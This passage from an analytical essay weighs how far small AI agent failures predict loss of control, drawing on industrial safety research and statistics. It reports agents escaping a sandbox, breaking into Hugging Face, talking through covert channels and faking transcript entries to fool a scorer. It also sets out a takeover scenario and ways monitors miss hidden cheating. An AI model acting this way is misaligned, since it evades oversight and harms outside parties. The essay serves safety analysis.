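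Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, 210 of them dangerous in this sense. If it halves the number of harmless ones, its total falls by about 40%, to 605, but its workers are in as much danger as before. Something similar may have happened across the United States, where the rate of recorded nonfatal injuries fell by 34% in ten years while the rate of deaths fell by only 12.5%.

The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether lesser incidents in one year predicted a death in the next. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.6, and each reported event without an injury raised them by 8%. But larger mines have more incidents of every kind. After Yorio and Moore adjusted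 for hours worked and other types of incident, the 6.6 fell to 1.37 and the 8% fell to 2%, and less severe injuries no longer predicted deaths. The events without injuries were still fairly serious, because the law requires mines to report events such as roof falls, fires and failed hoists, but not every minor mishap. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths at the same mine, with significant caveats.

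We can therefore learn something about large failures from small ones, mostly when they involve the same hazard. But neither the mine study nor the seven-company study provides much evidence about catastrophes, because the seven-company study deliberately left out fires and explosions that killed several people, and in the mine study Yorio and Moore counted a year with many deaths the same as a year with one.

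### Which agent failures are the dangerous ones?

A developer could sort agent failures in the same way, by the worst realistic result of a repeat instead of the actual loss. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about $800, and a thousand repeats would have cost about a thousand times as much. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent that could not finish a spreadsheet kept trying, and looked for a way to reach the internet through a shared software store. The incident cost OpenAI almost nothing, but two months later agents in the same position broke into Hugging Face.

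This is one pair of events, and it stands out because the second one happened. Other laboratories may have had many episodes like the one in May with no sequel. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) looks for recurring conditions in 22 incidents. In six, the agent had a task that it could not complete within its permitted scope, and in nine more the reports don't show whether it could. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In all seven incidents that involved several agents, the agents had improvised a way to communicate.

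These conditions look like the precursors in the seven-company study, but the audit has no comparison group, and impossible tasks may be common in uneventful runs too. OpenAI's records allow some comparison for one incident, since unsolved tasks came up far more often than solved ones on the agents' message board. Developers could make the same comparison for other conditions, because they have logs of runs where nothing went wrong.

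### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained large accidents differently. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Several trivial faults can then combine into a disaster. On this view, counting small faults is a poor way to predict disasters, because the danger depends on how the faults combine.

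Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the Hugging Face attack, and much of the theory fits. Perrow warned that safety devices add interactions of their own, and the agents used the Artifactory store, which was meant to keep them off the internet, to message each other and to reach the internet. The coupling was also tight, since the attack spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours.

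However, Perrow's theory is about accidents that good management cannot prevent. The July attack may not be one of them, because OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue, and stopping it might well have prevented the attack. The theory may be more useful as a guide to design, since designers can loosen the coupling between faults without predicting how they will combine. Railway's delay on deletions is one example.

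Perrow thought society should redesign or abandon some of these technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that society can instead accept some accidents and learn from them. Its example is the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled roughly a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team. The worm did limited damage, and experts could work out what had happened, so the argument holds only for accidents that do limited damage and can be understood.

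### What near-miss reports can establish

Aviation learns from near misses more systematically than most industries. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially, usually without penalty.

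A single report of this kind can show that a route to disaster exists, and often what prevented the disaster, but not how many other crews have come equally close. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have come to trust the reporting system. Reports also miss any danger that no crew has noticed.

Reports about AI agents have the same limits. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of recent incidents, quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. Of the sources the study examined, only the UK AI Security Institute's report gave the number of runs in which a failure could have happened. Pilots, however, report near misses because they share the danger with their passengers and want other crews to avoid it. A company that reports a near miss may lose customers, and an agent that has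 hidden something will not report it.

Unlike airlines, developers can record every run, including those that nobody thinks worth reporting. A complete log that included blocked actions would provide both the near misses and the number of runs, but it would still miss anything that the monitoring failed to recognise.

### From silence to safety

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times and finds no sabotage. If each run independently has a probability *p* of sabotage, and the company would notice every case, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies

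(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. For a million runs, it puts the rate below about 3 in a million.

If the company would notice only a fraction *d* of cases, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*).

| Share of cases the company would notice | Upper limit on the rate | Cases expected in a million runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
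| All | 3 in a million | 3 |
| One in ten | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| One in a hundred | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| None | No limit | Unknown |

Even the best of these limits may not be reassuring. At a rate of 3 in a million, a company that runs its agent a billion times a year could have 3,000 cases of sabotage. Most runs also offer no chance to sabotage anything important. If only one run in a thousand does, the million runs contain 1,000 opportunities, and even with a perfect monitor we could only conclude that the rate per opportunity is below 0.3%, not 3 in a million. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same circumstances, so a million similar runs provide less evidence than a million independent ones.

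Silence is weak evidence about a single hidden plot, too. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has sabotaged a project, and searches with a method that would find such sabotage one time in ten. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

A method that would succeed nine times in ten would bring it down to about 1.1%.

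The value of *d* is usually unknown, and it is probably lowest for the most skilful concealment. At OpenAI, more than a dozen agents helped develop a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that they found at least 96 transcripts with such false entries. The agents had left their written reasoning intact, and they sometimes described the trick in it. Recent models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, so investigators may not be able to rely on it again.

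Training can also reduce the number of alarms a monitor raises. Cotra warns that if a company discards only the training runs in which a monitor catches cheating, the model still gets rewarded for cheating that the monitor misses. It may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. Fewer alarms could therefore mean that the agent has stopped cheating or that it has become better at hiding it.

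### Are the 2026 incidents warnings of loss of control?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Cotra went further in an essay giving her personal view, writing that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had moved along several dimensions, not the probability of a takeover. The dimensions were the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how much they deceived.

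She then describes a chain of events she considers plausible. Agents set up a hidden group inside an AI company, which she expects leading agents to be able to do within about six months of the August essay. The group weakens the systems meant to detect it and recruits newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents control the development of their successors. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems.

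The first step beyond small failures is the best-supported part of this case. OpenAI has described rewarding workarounds in training, such as copying a hidden software library, but these took place inside its own systems. The company has described no training that rewarded breaking into another firm. If there was none, the model extended a habit it learned from minor cheating to a much more serious act. That habit would be the shared cause Heinrich's theory requires, although it would connect minor cheating to a break-in, not to a takeover.

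The agents' apparent willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group is more ambiguous. Some ended their own runs to test ideas for the others, and one gave in after another pressed it to keep its promise. But many believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.

Sceptics reply that the agents lacked the kind of aim a takeover would need. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said the incident showed no sign of scheming, where a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. He spoke in July, before the investigators reported the false entries in the transcripts. But those entries were meant to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra agrees that the agents seemed uninterested in hiding from people.

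Cotra's estimate of "more than 50%" also has no agreed unit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the attack at Level 2 on a scale where Level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control. The levels may not be equally far apart, so this rating neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. In February, before the attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described it as unclear whether existing misbehaviour foreshadows anything that could contribute to loss of control. The attack makes that connection more likely, but nobody has observed the later steps in Cotra's chain.

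### Or were they failures of engineering?

Others think the agents' motives are the wrong subject. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that OpenAI turned off its safeguards, built a poor sandbox and then described the result as proof of how powerful its models were. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says basic engineering practices would have prevented it, and that talk of the models' intent helps the company avoid responsibility.

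This view explains why the attack happened in that particular system and leads to remedies that would help even if the models had no dangerous tendencies. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments and liability for harm to outsiders. She thinks an emergency power to shut models down would address the wrong problem. She concedes that safety researchers had predicted an agent attack of this kind and that others had dismissed it as speculation.

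Klonick wrote in July that someone had "left the door open". OpenAI's August report suggests that containment was in place but weak, since the agents combined several previously unknown flaws and found another way out after a repair. This makes the models more capable than she acknowledged, but it also strengthens her case against the company, which had kept testing after a clear warning.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that OpenAI may have botched the test environment, but argues that treating the attack as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. The UK institute's tests support this argument. All seven models there had internet access, yet Mythos 5 attacked real targets in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models did so in none of their 44 runs. If those 44 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the five models' average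 attack rate below about 7%. They were not fully independent, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. Still, internet access alone cannot explain why some models attacked real targets and others didn't.

Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 also counts against a purely operational explanation. *Deviant Machines* reports that in July the company still described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Inadequate containment and the models' tendencies both contributed to the incidents, just as permissions and the agent's behaviour both contributed to PocketOS's data loss. Better containment is still the more dependable remedy for the near future, because engineers can test it more easily than they can test a model's motives.

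### Threats that leave no trace

Both sides of that dispute rely on failures that somebody noticed. Agents might learn to hide and to judge an attack's chances of success before they become able to take control of a company. They would then have good reason to avoid attempts that were likely to fail, so the early failures that people expect as warnings might never come. People who had learned to look for dramatic break-ins could take their absence as a sign of safety.

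So far, these abilities have not developed in that order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled at hacking but showed poor judgement. They searched for information they did not need and left their plans in plain English. Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to people, perhaps because companies will include human judgement in training. Such agents might divert computing power or corrupt the next model's training data without attacking any outsider who could raise the alarm. She therefore thinks the Hugging Face attack may be the clearest warning anyone gets.

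Public attention is a poor way to choose which failures to study, even among those that leave traces. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but the case received far less notice than the July incidents. It suggests that the July incidents may have drawn more attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed their importance. A threat model based on famous cases would give too little weight to this kind of misuse.

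The worry about hidden threats is hard to test with incident records, because both an incident and the lack of one can fit it. Experiments that estimate *d* can help, and METR has begun running them by trying to get harmful actions past companies' monitoring. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, a million independent runs without an alarm would put the rate of similar sabotage below about 3.3 per million runs. This estimate would hold only for sabotage no better hidden than the planted acts, so the testers would need to make those acts at least as subtle as anything the agent could manage.
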